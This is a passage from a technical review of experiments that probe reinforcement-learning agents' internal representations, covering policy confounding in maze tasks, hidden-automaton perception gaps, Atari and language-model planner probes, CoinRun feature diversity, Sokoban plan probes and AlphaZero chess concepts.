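To test whether trained agents develop this habit, Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that learns only from data collected by the current policy. They then evaluated the agents in a second maze, where ice in the middle makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent could follow the same trajectories in the original maze by choosing to change paths, so the ice only forces it into states that it has stopped visiting.

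The returns (total rewards), averaged over ten random seeds, rose in both mazes at first. Once the agents had committed to their paths, their return fell in the icy maze, where they could no longer choose the correct goal after slipping. They continued to do well in the original maze.

### Ignoring a signal and losing it

Besides returns, Suau and colleagues measured how much the network's output depended on the signal. They took the stack of the last ten observations that the network receives, switched the signal in it from green to purple, and left everything else unchanged. They then compared the two resulting sets of action probabilities, p and q, by their KL divergence,

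Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

which is zero when the two are identical. Before training, the signal had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps of training, it had a strong effect in the top right cell of the maze. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared after 100,000, while the effect at the start had grown. The network had thus learned to use the signal late in the maze and then stopped using it.

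They did not fit probes to the activations, so the hidden layers may well have still carried the signal. The agent reaches the goal in eight steps, so the signal is still in the ten-observation stack when the agent arrives. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a linear classifier could recover a single input bit with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

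Training may weaken information that the network doesn't use, though. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on shapes with different colours and textures. Features that were irrelevant to the task became harder to decode than in an untrained network, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance. When two features predicted the label equally well, one became much easier to decode than the other, and the weaker one sometimes fell below its untrained level. Location and signal are such a pair once the agent has settled on its paths.

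A recurrent network is more likely to lose the signal, because it receives only the current observation and must store anything older in its own memory. If the policy no longer needs the signal, nothing in the reward favours keeping it there, and limited memory may even favour dropping it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an observation reveals with certainty what the agent saw earlier, a shorter history predicts the next observation equally well. In the paper's navigation experiments, a simple agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward than one with 64 that could not. The theorem concerns clues that the environment provides, whereas in the Frozen T-Maze the agent's own policy turns location into a clue.

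### What a probe for the signal would read

*Bad Habits* contains no probing experiment, so the consequences for probes are an inference. An investigator could, for example, record activations from a settled agent in the original maze and fit a linear probe for the colour of the signal.

In the agent's own episodes, at every step after the first, the agent is on the upper path if the signal was green and on the lower path if it was purple. After a slip, it is on the opposite path. If the network has dropped the signal and kept only the location, a probe for the signal's colour can still score 100% on held-out episodes by reading the location, but it will give the wrong colour every time after a slip.

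A network that kept both variables can produce the same error. If it stores the signal as p·x and the location as q·m, the minimum-norm probe is exact on the usual paths, and after a slip its readout is

x·(p² − q²)/(p² + q²)

The readout has the right sign only if the network stores the signal more strongly than the location. This is the lock and the lamp again, with the policy in place of the corridor's working lamps. Accuracy in the different cases would be as follows, where the last column is for a probe refitted on equal numbers of usual and slipped states:

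| What the network stores | Usual paths | After a slip | Refitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both, location stronger | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both, signal stronger | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle case may well be common. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute an easy feature and a hard one. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in their activations. In the maze, the network receives the current location directly at every step and uses it to choose actions, whereas the signal is an old observation that the policy no longer uses.

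For the crossed test from the previous section, the refitting data have to include both usual and slipped states. If the ice always moves the agent to the other path, then m = −x in every state beyond the ice, just as every lamp was broken in the misleading version of the target.

The agent's behaviour also can't show whether the network has lost the signal. An agent that heads for the wrong goal after a slip may have lost it, or its hidden layers may carry the signal while its output layer doesn't use it. Either could produce low returns in the icy maze. Allchin pairs probes on an agent's own rollouts with probes on random play, which comes closer to the measurement missing here.

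### Other habits and some remedies

*Bad Habits* tests two more environments. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at the beginning of a corridor and open a door at the end, but it observes only its location. During training it always starts at the left end and has the key by the third cell, so it can rely on its location instead of memory. In the evaluation, it starts near the door without the key.

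Diversion shows that the problem does not depend on memory. Each observation consists of seven bits for the agent's column and one for its row. The network can ignore the row bit on the learned path, which stays in the top row, but a diversion sign in the evaluation maze forces the agent into the bottom row. An investigator would notice this gap more easily than the one in the Frozen T-Maze, because the agent's own episodes contain only the label "top row", and a probe for the row cannot be fitted to a single label.

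A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful, as the step count was for the agent that always took the same route through a long maze. Suau and colleagues show that a π-minimal representation may therefore contain variables that appear in no minimal representation. Their example, in which the time step reveals the agent's location, draws on earlier work by Song and colleagues, who found that game-playing agents used timers and background clouds as clues to their progress.

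PPO's evaluation return rose and then declined in all three environments. Agents trained with DQN (deep Q-network) performed optimally in both the original and the altered versions. DQN learns from a buffer of stored experience, much of which comes from earlier policies. This makes its training off-policy, regardless of what data is later used for probing.

The buffer has to be large enough to hold old experience. When Suau and colleagues reduced it from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's return in the icy maze fell as well, because recent and very similar episodes filled the buffer. Continuing to take 10% of actions at random helped even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze. Added randomness also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

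### The role of the advantage function

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examines why some on-policy training avoids the problem. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more or less likely according to a score. The score can be the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. More often it is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from s under the current policy. Subtracting V(s) makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

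Suau shows that the subtraction has another effect when V depends only on the representation Φ(s). The advantage then equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs with the same Φ(s), and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. As a pair becomes more common, the first factor and the update both shrink towards zero, while rare pairs keep most of their weight.

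For a numerical example, Suau uses a version of Key2Door with seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent starts in cell 2. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, and each step costs 0.01. The table shows the advantage of moving right from cell 6, next to the door, when the representation contains only the location:

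| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key in cell 6 | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values are 1 with the key and 0 without it in every row. An agent that learns from Q-values therefore gets a full-sized update towards "move right in cell 6" from each of the many samples with the key, and no update from the rare samples without it. If the agent learns from advantages instead, samples with the key soon have almost no effect, while a rare sample without the key has a strong one.

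The table also suggests why random actions did not help in Key2Door. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key 83% of the time when it is in cell 6. A good agent that chooses 20% of its actions at random from two options still takes the best one about 90% of the time. According to the last row of the table, such an agent almost never reaches cell 6 without the key. The original Key2Door differs in some details, but its agent also had to pass the key's end of the corridor first.

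Suau trained agents on Q-values and on advantages in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE, with ten seeds each. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered environments, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones.

This seems to conflict with *Bad Habits*, since PPO normally uses advantages and failed there. Suau's explanation is that most PPO implementations normalise the advantages within each batch, which undoes the scaling by turning very small advantages into ordinary-sized ones. In Key2Door, agents trained with normalisation failed the evaluation. Larger batches partly made up for the use of Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

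Suau repeated the signal-switching test. After 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on Q-values ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while the agent trained on advantages used it throughout. The advantage-trained agent also kept taking a variety of routes, whereas the other always took the same path for each colour. This variety would itself help probing, because the agent's on-policy data would contain states in which location does not reveal the signal. It also complicates the explanation of the result, since an agent with varied routes needs the signal, and this may be part of why its network kept using it.

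The theorem assumes that the estimate of Q comes at least partly from real outcomes in the full state. If the estimate comes from a network that receives only Φ(s), the result no longer holds in this form. Suau makes no claim about complex environments, because all three mazes were built to expose policy confounding.

### What early exploration leaves behind

Before its policy settled, the agent explored and had a use for variables that the final policy doesn't need. If the network retains what it learned then, its representation may be broader than the final policy requires.

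Igl, Farquhar and colleagues provide evidence that early data have lasting effects in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers for 2,500 epochs (passes through the training data) and altered the data during the first 1,000, for example by starting with a small part of the dataset or with wrong labels. Final accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but accuracy on new images remained lower even after 1,500 epochs on the full, correct data. They attribute this to "legacy features", which a network learns early and keeps using if they are reasonably useful for the later data.

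A further experiment by Igl and colleagues supports this account. They trained networks first on altered data and then on correct data, and used linear classifiers on the frozen layers to measure how useful the early features were. Early features that allowed only about 30% accuracy on the full dataset did little harm to the final network, but those that allowed about 60% led to a marked drop in its performance. In the latter cases, the final networks' activations were also spread over more directions, as one would expect if the networks still used old features alongside new ones.

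Lampinen and colleagues also found that the hard feature took up a larger share of a network's activations when they trained the network on it before the easy one. By analogy, a signal that the agent needed early on might remain prominent after location has made it redundant.

However, a network that retains old features does not necessarily generalise better. In Igl and colleagues' experiments, the old features made generalisation worse. They trained a fresh network to imitate the current agent on the agent's own data, then replaced the old network with it, which improved performance on unseen levels of several games. In the Frozen T-Maze, the same procedure could make generalisation worse if it were applied at the end of training. The fresh network would see only episodes in which location and signal agree, so it would not need to learn the signal.

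The heatmaps in *Bad Habits* are also evidence against relying on early exploration, since the signal influenced later actions at 10,000 steps but no longer did by 100,000. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) reports a similar decline in how much an agent's actions vary with its internal information when the current observation stays the same. This dependence shrank as training continued on data in which some hidden conditions were much more common than others, and it did so before performance under changed conditions deteriorated. Both results concern actions, so the agents may have retained the information even as its influence on their actions weakened.

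Evidence from outside these small mazes is less direct. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. They trained 30 agents each on the control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the learned models' predicted rewards with the true rewards. The predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data. This happened even though MuZero trains on a replay buffer of experience from earlier policies, so such a buffer does not guarantee accuracy away from the agent's usual behaviour.

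Exploration can also continue throughout training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) tests Explore-Go, a method that begins every episode with a phase of pure exploration, so the agent must solve the task from many different starting points. Agents trained this way generalised better to situations that they could not have reached during training. In the published version of the paper, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) add that training on extra states can reduce accuracy. An agent with limited training time may therefore have to give up some precision on its usual states to retain variables that matter only in other states.

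## Experiments that compare state distributions

An agent's policy determines both the data its network learns from and the states in an on-policy probe dataset. So if probes on two datasets score differently, the cause may be the networks, the probe data or both. An experiment can separate these causes by keeping a trained network fixed and changing only the probe data. Allchin did this with the agents that steer hidden automata.

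### The hidden-automaton environment

Each task consists of an automaton with a few states and a rule δ that gives the next state for every state and symbol. An episode is a sequence of symbols. At each step, with probability p (normally 0.5), the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, the time remaining and whether it controls the current step, but never the state. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

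In the parity task, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent needs an even number at the end. In mod_5, the symbols form a binary number, and the state is its remainder after division by 5. Each new symbol a changes the remainder from q to 2q + a, modulo 5. The agent can always work out the state from the symbols. The probe tests whether the network keeps up this running calculation.

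Since the automaton is known, Allchin can compute the best possible success rate by working backwards from the end of the episode. With r steps left, it is

V(q, r) = p·max V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p)·mean V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

where the maximum and the mean run over the symbols a, and V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. In parity with p = 0.5, the agent controls the last symbol half the time and can then always make the count even. In the other half, the outcome is a coin toss. The best success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by this optimum.

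Agents trained with A2C, a fairly weak on-policy algorithm, apparently learned nothing useful on parity. Even after 30,000 iterations, their normalised score was 0.67 and the probe for the state stayed at chance. Random play gets the same score after the division, because it succeeds half the time and 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67. Allchin describes the result as a persistent reward shortcut, but a checksum task with 20 states is a better example of success without the state. Agents earned a high reward on that task, and the probe score was only 0.03.

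### Recovery and capacity

Allchin's probe is a linear classifier on the features the policy uses to compute its action. The probe's recovery score is its accuracy corrected for the majority baseline. Allchin counts an automaton as a perception gap if this score averages below 0.5 across the automaton's training runs.

Low recovery could mean that this type of network can't do the calculation. To rule this out, Allchin trained separate networks of the same type on labeled data to identify the true state during random play. Recurrent networks, the type used in the main experiment, reached an accuracy of about 1.0, even on sequences longer than those in training. A plain transformer reached only 0.55 on longer parity sequences, so a low probe score for that architecture would have been ambiguous.

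This supervised capacity test trains every weight in the network, whereas refitting a probe changes only the readout. If capacity is high and recovery is low, the agent's network could have learned the state but did not represent it in a form that a linear probe can read.

### The same agents on two distributions

Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained recurrent agents on each with PPO, using five random seeds. Probes on the agents' own rollouts found 106 perception gaps. Probes on the same frozen networks during uniformly random play found 112. The overlap was large:

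| | Gap on random play | No gap on random play |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on own rollouts | 102 | 4 |
| No gap on own rollouts | 10 | 37 |

The label changed for 14 automata, or about 9%. Allchin attributes the ten new gaps to the narrow range of states the agent visited, which had made the on-policy probes look better than they should have. The effect also appeared in mod_5, from a separate set of hand-designed tasks, where recovery fell from 0.48 on the agent's own rollouts to 0.26 on random play. If the five remainders were equally common, these figures would correspond to accuracies of about 58% and 41%.

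The agents' rollouts included at least 93% of the automaton's states on average, so the datasets differed mainly in how often each state occurred. A few automata could still have had a state missing from the rollouts, which would lower coverage to 86% for an automaton with seven states.

Uneven frequency alone can raise recovery considerably. Take an automaton with six states and a network that distinguishes two of them but confuses the other four. Suppose the agent spends 45% of its time in each of the first two and 2.5% in each of the rest. The best probe is right 92.5% of the time, and always naming the commonest state is right 45% of the time, so recovery is

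(0.925 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.86

When all six states are equally common, the best probe is right half the time and recovery drops to (0.5 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.167) = 0.4. The network is the same in both cases and the agent visits every state, but only the first dataset gives a score above Allchin's threshold. The recovery formula corrects for the frequency of the most common state, but this does not remove the effect of the other states being rare.

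The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, so Allchin also tried values from 0.3 to 0.7. The number of gaps rose from 86 to 116 on the agents' own rollouts and from 96 to 125 on random play. Random play gave 5 to 10 more gaps at every threshold. Using a probe with one hidden layer made little difference, giving 109 gaps on random play.

Some automata have states that a network doesn't need to distinguish to play well. Allchin merged states with the same optimal values and actions at every remaining length and scored the on-policy probes again, and no automaton's label changed.

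### Refitted probes without a transfer test

Allchin trained a new probe on random play instead of reusing the one trained on the agent's own rollouts. He scored each probe only on the distribution it was trained on, so the fall from 0.48 to 0.26 in mod_5 does not measure how badly an on-policy probe does on unfamiliar states.

The refitted probe's score is a rough upper limit on what a transferred probe would have scored, because the refitted probe is close to the best linear probe for random play. A transferred probe might have done much worse. Fitting to the wrong states also can't explain the ten new gaps, since probes fitted to states from random play still had low scores. The networks either did not represent the state well enough across random play or represented it in a form that neither kind of probe could recover.

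The design isolates the effect of the probe data because the weights stay fixed, but it changes the training and test portions of those data together. Random play does not always lower recovery, since four automata stopped being gaps. Random play supplies more examples of states that an agent seldom visits, and it may weaken the majority baseline.

The environment chooses half the symbols and so pushes agents into states they would not have chosen, which probably keeps the difference small. An agent in full control could avoid many more states, and the gap between its own rollouts and random play might then be larger. Uniformly random play covers a broader distribution of states than the agent's own play, but it isn't a sample of dangerous states.

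### Which automata hide their state

Allchin also looked for a property that predicts perception gaps before training, and considered whether the automaton is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. In such an automaton, past symbols always stay relevant to the current state, so the network must keep accumulating them. Of the 103 permutation automata in the sample, 86 had gaps on the agents' own rollouts and 93 had gaps on random play. Of the other 50 automata, 20 had gaps on the agents' rollouts and 19 on random play, so agents can fail to learn the state in these automata too. The on-policy data slightly understated the relationship between permutation automata and gaps.

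A likely reason is that later random symbols erase the effect of early actions on the reward. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely whatever the agent did before. For an agent that doesn't yet react to the symbols, Allchin proves that an action s steps before the end can change the expected chance of success by at most

2√|Q| · (p + (1 − p)σ)^s

where |Q| is the number of states and σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. Parity has σ = 0, so with p = 0.5 the limit ten steps before the end is about 0.003. Such an agent gets almost no signal from its early actions that would teach its network to track the state.

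The training algorithm also matters. On parity, replacing A2C with PPO raised the probe's margin over the majority baseline from 0.01 to 0.20, or from 0.02 to 0.20 when both used the same discounted rewards. On the three-state counter mod_3, five times as much training with A2C raised the margin from 0.02 to 0.34. In these comparisons, changing the network's training also changes the probe data, because each policy produces its own rollouts.

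### The study's interventions and limits

Allchin tested two changes to the mod_5 task. One added a "hold" symbol that leaves the state as it is. The other showed the agent a symbol identifying the current state at 10% of steps, either alone or together with an extra training objective, to predict the next observed symbol. The last column gives the probe's accuracy minus that of the majority baseline, which is a different measure from recovery:

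| Version of mod_5 | Normalised reward | Probe gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With hold symbol | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| State shown at 10% of steps | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| State shown, plus prediction objective | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The original's result varied widely between seeds, but the improvements are large. Most of the gain in reward in the last row comes from occasionally observing the state. The extra objective mattered more on sequences longer than those in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

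Allchin also edited activations directly in seven policies whose training included an objective that made the network represent the state. In 32% to 68% of cases, moving the activations along the probe's direction for a different state changed the preferred action to the one the automaton's rule predicts. Random changes of the same size did so in 0% to 21% of cases. These policies evidently used the state, but the experiment does not cover agents that had to discover it from reward alone.

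The automata are small, and Allchin chose the sample to include many hard ones. Permutation automata over which the agent has little control make up only about 1% of suitable random automata, so 106 out of 153 is not an estimate of how common perception gaps are in general.

A trial with the language model Qwen2.5-3B did not reproduce a perception gap in an agent that earned a high reward. On mod_7 with eight symbols, a probe on the model before any reinforcement learning already had a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance was 0.14. After one training run collapsed to a reward below that of random play, the probe still scored 0.78. For a pretrained model, a high probe score is weak evidence of what the model learned from the task unless it is compared with the original model's score.

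### Random and skilled play in Atari

An earlier benchmark also used two state distributions, though it was built to compare methods of training image encoders. Anand and colleagues used annotated code for 22 Atari games to find which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held positions, scores and other variables, so they could label every frame automatically.

One dataset came from a random player and the other from a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps. The trained agent's actions were already random to some extent, because Anand and colleagues sampled them from its action probabilities, and they replaced a further 20% with uniformly random ones. The main text reports the results for the random player and an appendix those for the PPO agent. These are the mean F1 scores over the 22 games, with the same frame counts for both:

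| Encoder or baseline | Random player | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM, the paper's own method | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Every average score is lower on the PPO agent's data, but most rows don't isolate the effect of the probe data. The network trained on the labels changed with the dataset by design. The other trained encoders probably changed too, because the paper describes the two ways of collecting data for the whole procedure and doesn't separate the encoder's data from the probe's. Only the untrained network did not depend on the dataset, and its average score fell from 0.44 to 0.38. It scored lower in 15 games, higher in five and the same in two.

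Even this drop doesn't mean that the network carried less information about the states in skilled play. The majority rule's score fell as well, which suggests that the labels had become harder to guess. The untrained network's score rose slightly for the position of the player's character, from 0.31 to 0.34. For game scores, clocks, lives and similar displays, it fell from 0.58 to 0.44, the largest decline in any category, while the majority rule's score fell from 0.13 to 0.05. A skilled player reaches higher scores and later parts of a game, so these variables take more values. A trained policy can therefore produce a broader dataset than a random one, at least in games where random play soon ends in failure.

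Anand and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same kind of data, so their benchmark doesn't measure how well a probe fitted on random play works on skilled play, or vice versa.

### Variables that seldom change

Anand and colleagues also excluded variables that seldom change from the benchmark, dropping every variable with an entropy below 0.6. Entropy here is −Σ p log p over the variable's values, where p is the share of frames in which each value occurs. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. A warning light that is on in 1% of frames would also be dropped, because its entropy is about 0.08 bits. A variable with two values passes the cut-off only if the rarer value occurs in at least about 15% of frames when entropy is measured in bits, or about 29% when it is measured in natural units.

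The entropy cut-off is sensible for comparing encoders, because a probe can score well on an almost constant variable by always predicting its usual value. But it also removes rare events that an investigator may care about most. Entropy depends on which agent is playing, so the cut-off may have removed different variables from the two datasets, and the averages in the table may not cover quite the same labels.

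Another appendix contains probes that are on-policy except for the added random actions. Anand and colleagues probed the PPO agent's own network on the PPO data and found a mean F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network. The agent's network scored lower in 20 of the 22 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent earned no reward, its network scored 0.07 and the untrained network scored 0.68. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary. They did not repeat the test on the random player's data, which would have been the same kind of comparison as Allchin's.

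### Varying the training data of language-model planners

Other experiments change the training data of the network itself. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the language model gemma2-9b-instruct to write complete plans. They used two domains: Blocksworld, where a plan must turn one arrangement of blocks into another by moving one block at a time, and Logistics, which involves moving packages by aeroplane.

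The experiment used equal numbers of three kinds of training plan. The first is a random walk, which takes any valid action at each step and treats the state it ends in as the goal. Random walks often return to states they have just left, so the second kind, "Random walk++", forbids any action that leads back to a state already visited in that walk. The third kind consists of solutions from a conventional planning program. The models trained on each kind solved at least 97% of new problems of the sizes seen in training.

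To build the probe data, Emami and colleagues had each model write plans for 166 held-out problems and discarded the invalid ones. They cut off each valid plan at a random step and appended each possible next action, valid or not. The probe was used to classify the appended action as valid or invalid from the activations. The dataset is partly on-policy, because the model wrote the plan up to that point, and partly synthetic, because the model would never have chosen most of the appended actions.

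F1 reached about 1.0 in the middle and upper layers for all three kinds of training. The models' own probabilities gave a very different picture. Emami and colleagues counted how often a model ranked every valid next action above every invalid one, and also tested the Blocksworld models on problems with more blocks than the three to five in training:

| Training plans | Valid actions all ranked first, Blocksworld | Same, Logistics | Goals reached with 6 blocks | Goals reached with 8 blocks |
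|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 80% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walk++ | 36% | 33% | 53% | 6% |
| Planning program | 9% | 4% | 59% | 14% |

A probe could separate valid from invalid actions even in models that gave almost no probability to valid alternatives. Varying the training plans changed these models' outputs much more than it changed what a linear probe could read.

Emami and colleagues conclude that covering more states generally helps models recover the planning domain's rules. The table only partly supports this. Random walk++ was meant to cover more states than the plain random walk, but models trained on it were much worse at ranking actions. This is probably because, as the paper also suggests, random walk++ removes some valid actions from the training plans. In plain random walks, any valid action can follow a given state, whereas the planning program's solutions contain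 only useful actions. The ranking test therefore seems to reflect coverage of actions more than coverage of states. On larger problems, the planning program's solutions did about as well as random walk++, and results varied widely between training runs.

The probe scores also need some caution. Emami and colleagues split the samples at random, so different continuations of the same plan could appear in both training and test data. They report no probe on the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning contributed to the scores. Recovery of the state was also incomplete. In the models trained on random walks, a probe detected perfectly whether the robot arm was empty but was poor at identifying which block was on which.

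On the larger Blocksworld problems, action-validity probes still scored well for all three kinds of training, including the models that reached no goals. Emami and colleagues do not make clear whether they refitted these probes, so the result may show that the original probes transferred to the larger problems, or only that the models' representations still contained the information. The experiment varies the training plans, but each model also writes the partial plans from which its probe data come, so the design does not completely isolate the effect of either the training data or the probe data.

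### The diversity hypothesis

The earlier paper *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) varied training coverage for an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level, avoids enemies and other hazards, and collects a coin at the end. The game generates levels at random, so the number of different levels in training is easy to control.

Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as simple visual patterns or whole objects, if its training data vary enough at that level, and will not if they vary too little. Enough variation does not guarantee interpretable features, because a feature must also be useful for the task. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a small set of images for them. Consistent with the hypothesis,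 they found interpretable features for objects in the third of five convolutional layers and had much more difficulty in the others.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers then independently judged whether the features found in each network made sense, for example whether a feature consistently responded to the same object. The table gives averages of their published figures for five of the seven settings:

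| Training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

Performance on the training levels was nearly perfect throughout, so it did not reveal the differences in the other two columns. With 100 training levels, the agent's estimate of its future reward rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. The features behind this estimate focused on irrelevant background objects. This resembles policy confounding, but here the small set of levels, as well as the policy, made elapsed time a reliable clue.

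The interpretability judgements are less solid than the completion rates. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The smoothness of the reward estimates could also reveal to the researchers roughly how many levels an agent had trained on. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. *Understanding RL Vision* calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

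Hilton and colleagues also used no probes with known labels. They extracted features from observations of each agent's own play and judged them by eye. A low rating might therefore mean that the network lacked a feature for an object, or that the extraction method missed it. The agents' training data differed by design, but the observations used to find the features may have differed too. Fitting linear probes for coin and enemy positions on the same set of frames for every agent would have separated the effect of training from that of the probe data.

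## Case studies of game-playing agents

Allchin could compute the true state of an automaton no matter who had chosen the symbols. Many properties of a board position, such as whether a queen is under attack, likewise don't depend on how the position arose. Researchers probing for these properties can take positions from almost anywhere, and have used human games, games between agents, and boards generated by a program. Other properties concern what the agent will do next, and the choice of positions for probing them is much narrower.

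### A Sokoban agent's future moves

Bush and colleagues probed for properties of this second kind. Their Sokoban agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A single bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead is valuable. The agent is a recurrent network with no explicit model of the game. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move.

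To find out whether this memory contains a plan, they gave every square two labels. The agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never, with "never" meaning the event won't happen again in the episode. The labels change as the game goes on. For example, once the agent has stepped onto a square, the approach label refers to the agent's next visit, if there is one.

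The simplest probe reads only the 32 numbers for the square in question, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The 3,000 training episodes contained 106,600 transitions, or about 6.8 million labelled squares, and the 1,000 test episodes contained 25,700 transitions. Neighbouring squares and steps are far from independent, but a probe this small has little room to overfit. A larger version reads a 3 × 3 block of squares. Averaging the published F1 scores over the five labels gives these macro F1 scores:

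| Label | Squares the probe reads | Raw board | Best layer of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The wider view helps the probe on the raw board a great deal but the probe on the network only a little, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the corresponding place in its memory. The published precision and recall figures imply that "never" is the correct answer for roughly 80% of squares for the first label and 90% for the second. All the probes on the network had an F1 of about 0.98 or more for "never" and between 0.72 and 0.94 for the four directions.

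### Labels that depend on the agent's behaviour

The correct label for a Sokoban square depends on both the position and the agent's policy, so the agent's own episodes are the natural source of data. Labels from human solutions would describe the human's plan, and a probe fitted to them would be trained to detect a plan that the agent may not have.

The agent's memory also makes it hard to use positions from other players' games. If the agent is given the first half of a human solution, its memory will reflect moves it would not have made. An investigator who wants broader coverage can instead run the agent on new levels, where it starts with an empty memory and can keep playing to produce the labels.

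Bush and colleagues also probed the agent after every million transitions for the first 50 million of its training. They fitted new probes for each checkpoint, using 1,000 training episodes and 500 test episodes run with that checkpoint, because the agent's behaviour, and therefore the correct labels, had changed. The plans became readable early in training, during the same period that the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

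Collecting new data at each checkpoint keeps the labels correct, but the network, the positions and the labels then all change between checkpoints. An agent early in training may pick its moves partly at random, in which case even a perfect probe could not predict them all from its activations. Some of the rise in F1 could therefore come from more predictable behaviour rather than a better representation.

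In one experiment, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its memory 15 extra updates. The probes' F1 rose over these updates, as it should if the agent was improving a plan. Because the agent had not chosen to wait, the experiment was also a mild test of the probes outside ordinary play.

They also showed readouts, without scores, for much stranger levels: some with extra boxes and targets, some with walls that appear or disappear, and some with no agent on the board. Scoring the readouts against future behaviour would make little sense in the levels with no agent, because nothing will ever move and the correct label for every square is "never", even though the readouts show planned routes. Interventions on handcrafted levels, which made the agent take longer routes than it would have chosen, are better evidence that the probes' directions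 carry over to unfamiliar levels.

### AlphaZero on positions from human games

Much of this work builds on *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which studied a DeepMind program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The study probed only AlphaZero's network, which suggests moves and estimates the result of the game, and not the tree search that uses both outputs to choose a move.

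McGrath and colleagues took their positions from human games. They drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and sampled 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. Because they sampled positions instead of whole games, near-copies from the same game could end up in different sets. This should be uncommon, since 160,000 positions from 100,000 games is fewer than two per game on average.

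Programs computed all the labels. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which scores features such as king safety and combines them into a total. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 more, for features such as pinned pieces and contested files. Each layer of the network has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, and for numerical concepts they chose the probe's weights to minimise

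(1/N) Σ (wᵀh + b − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ| + λ|b|

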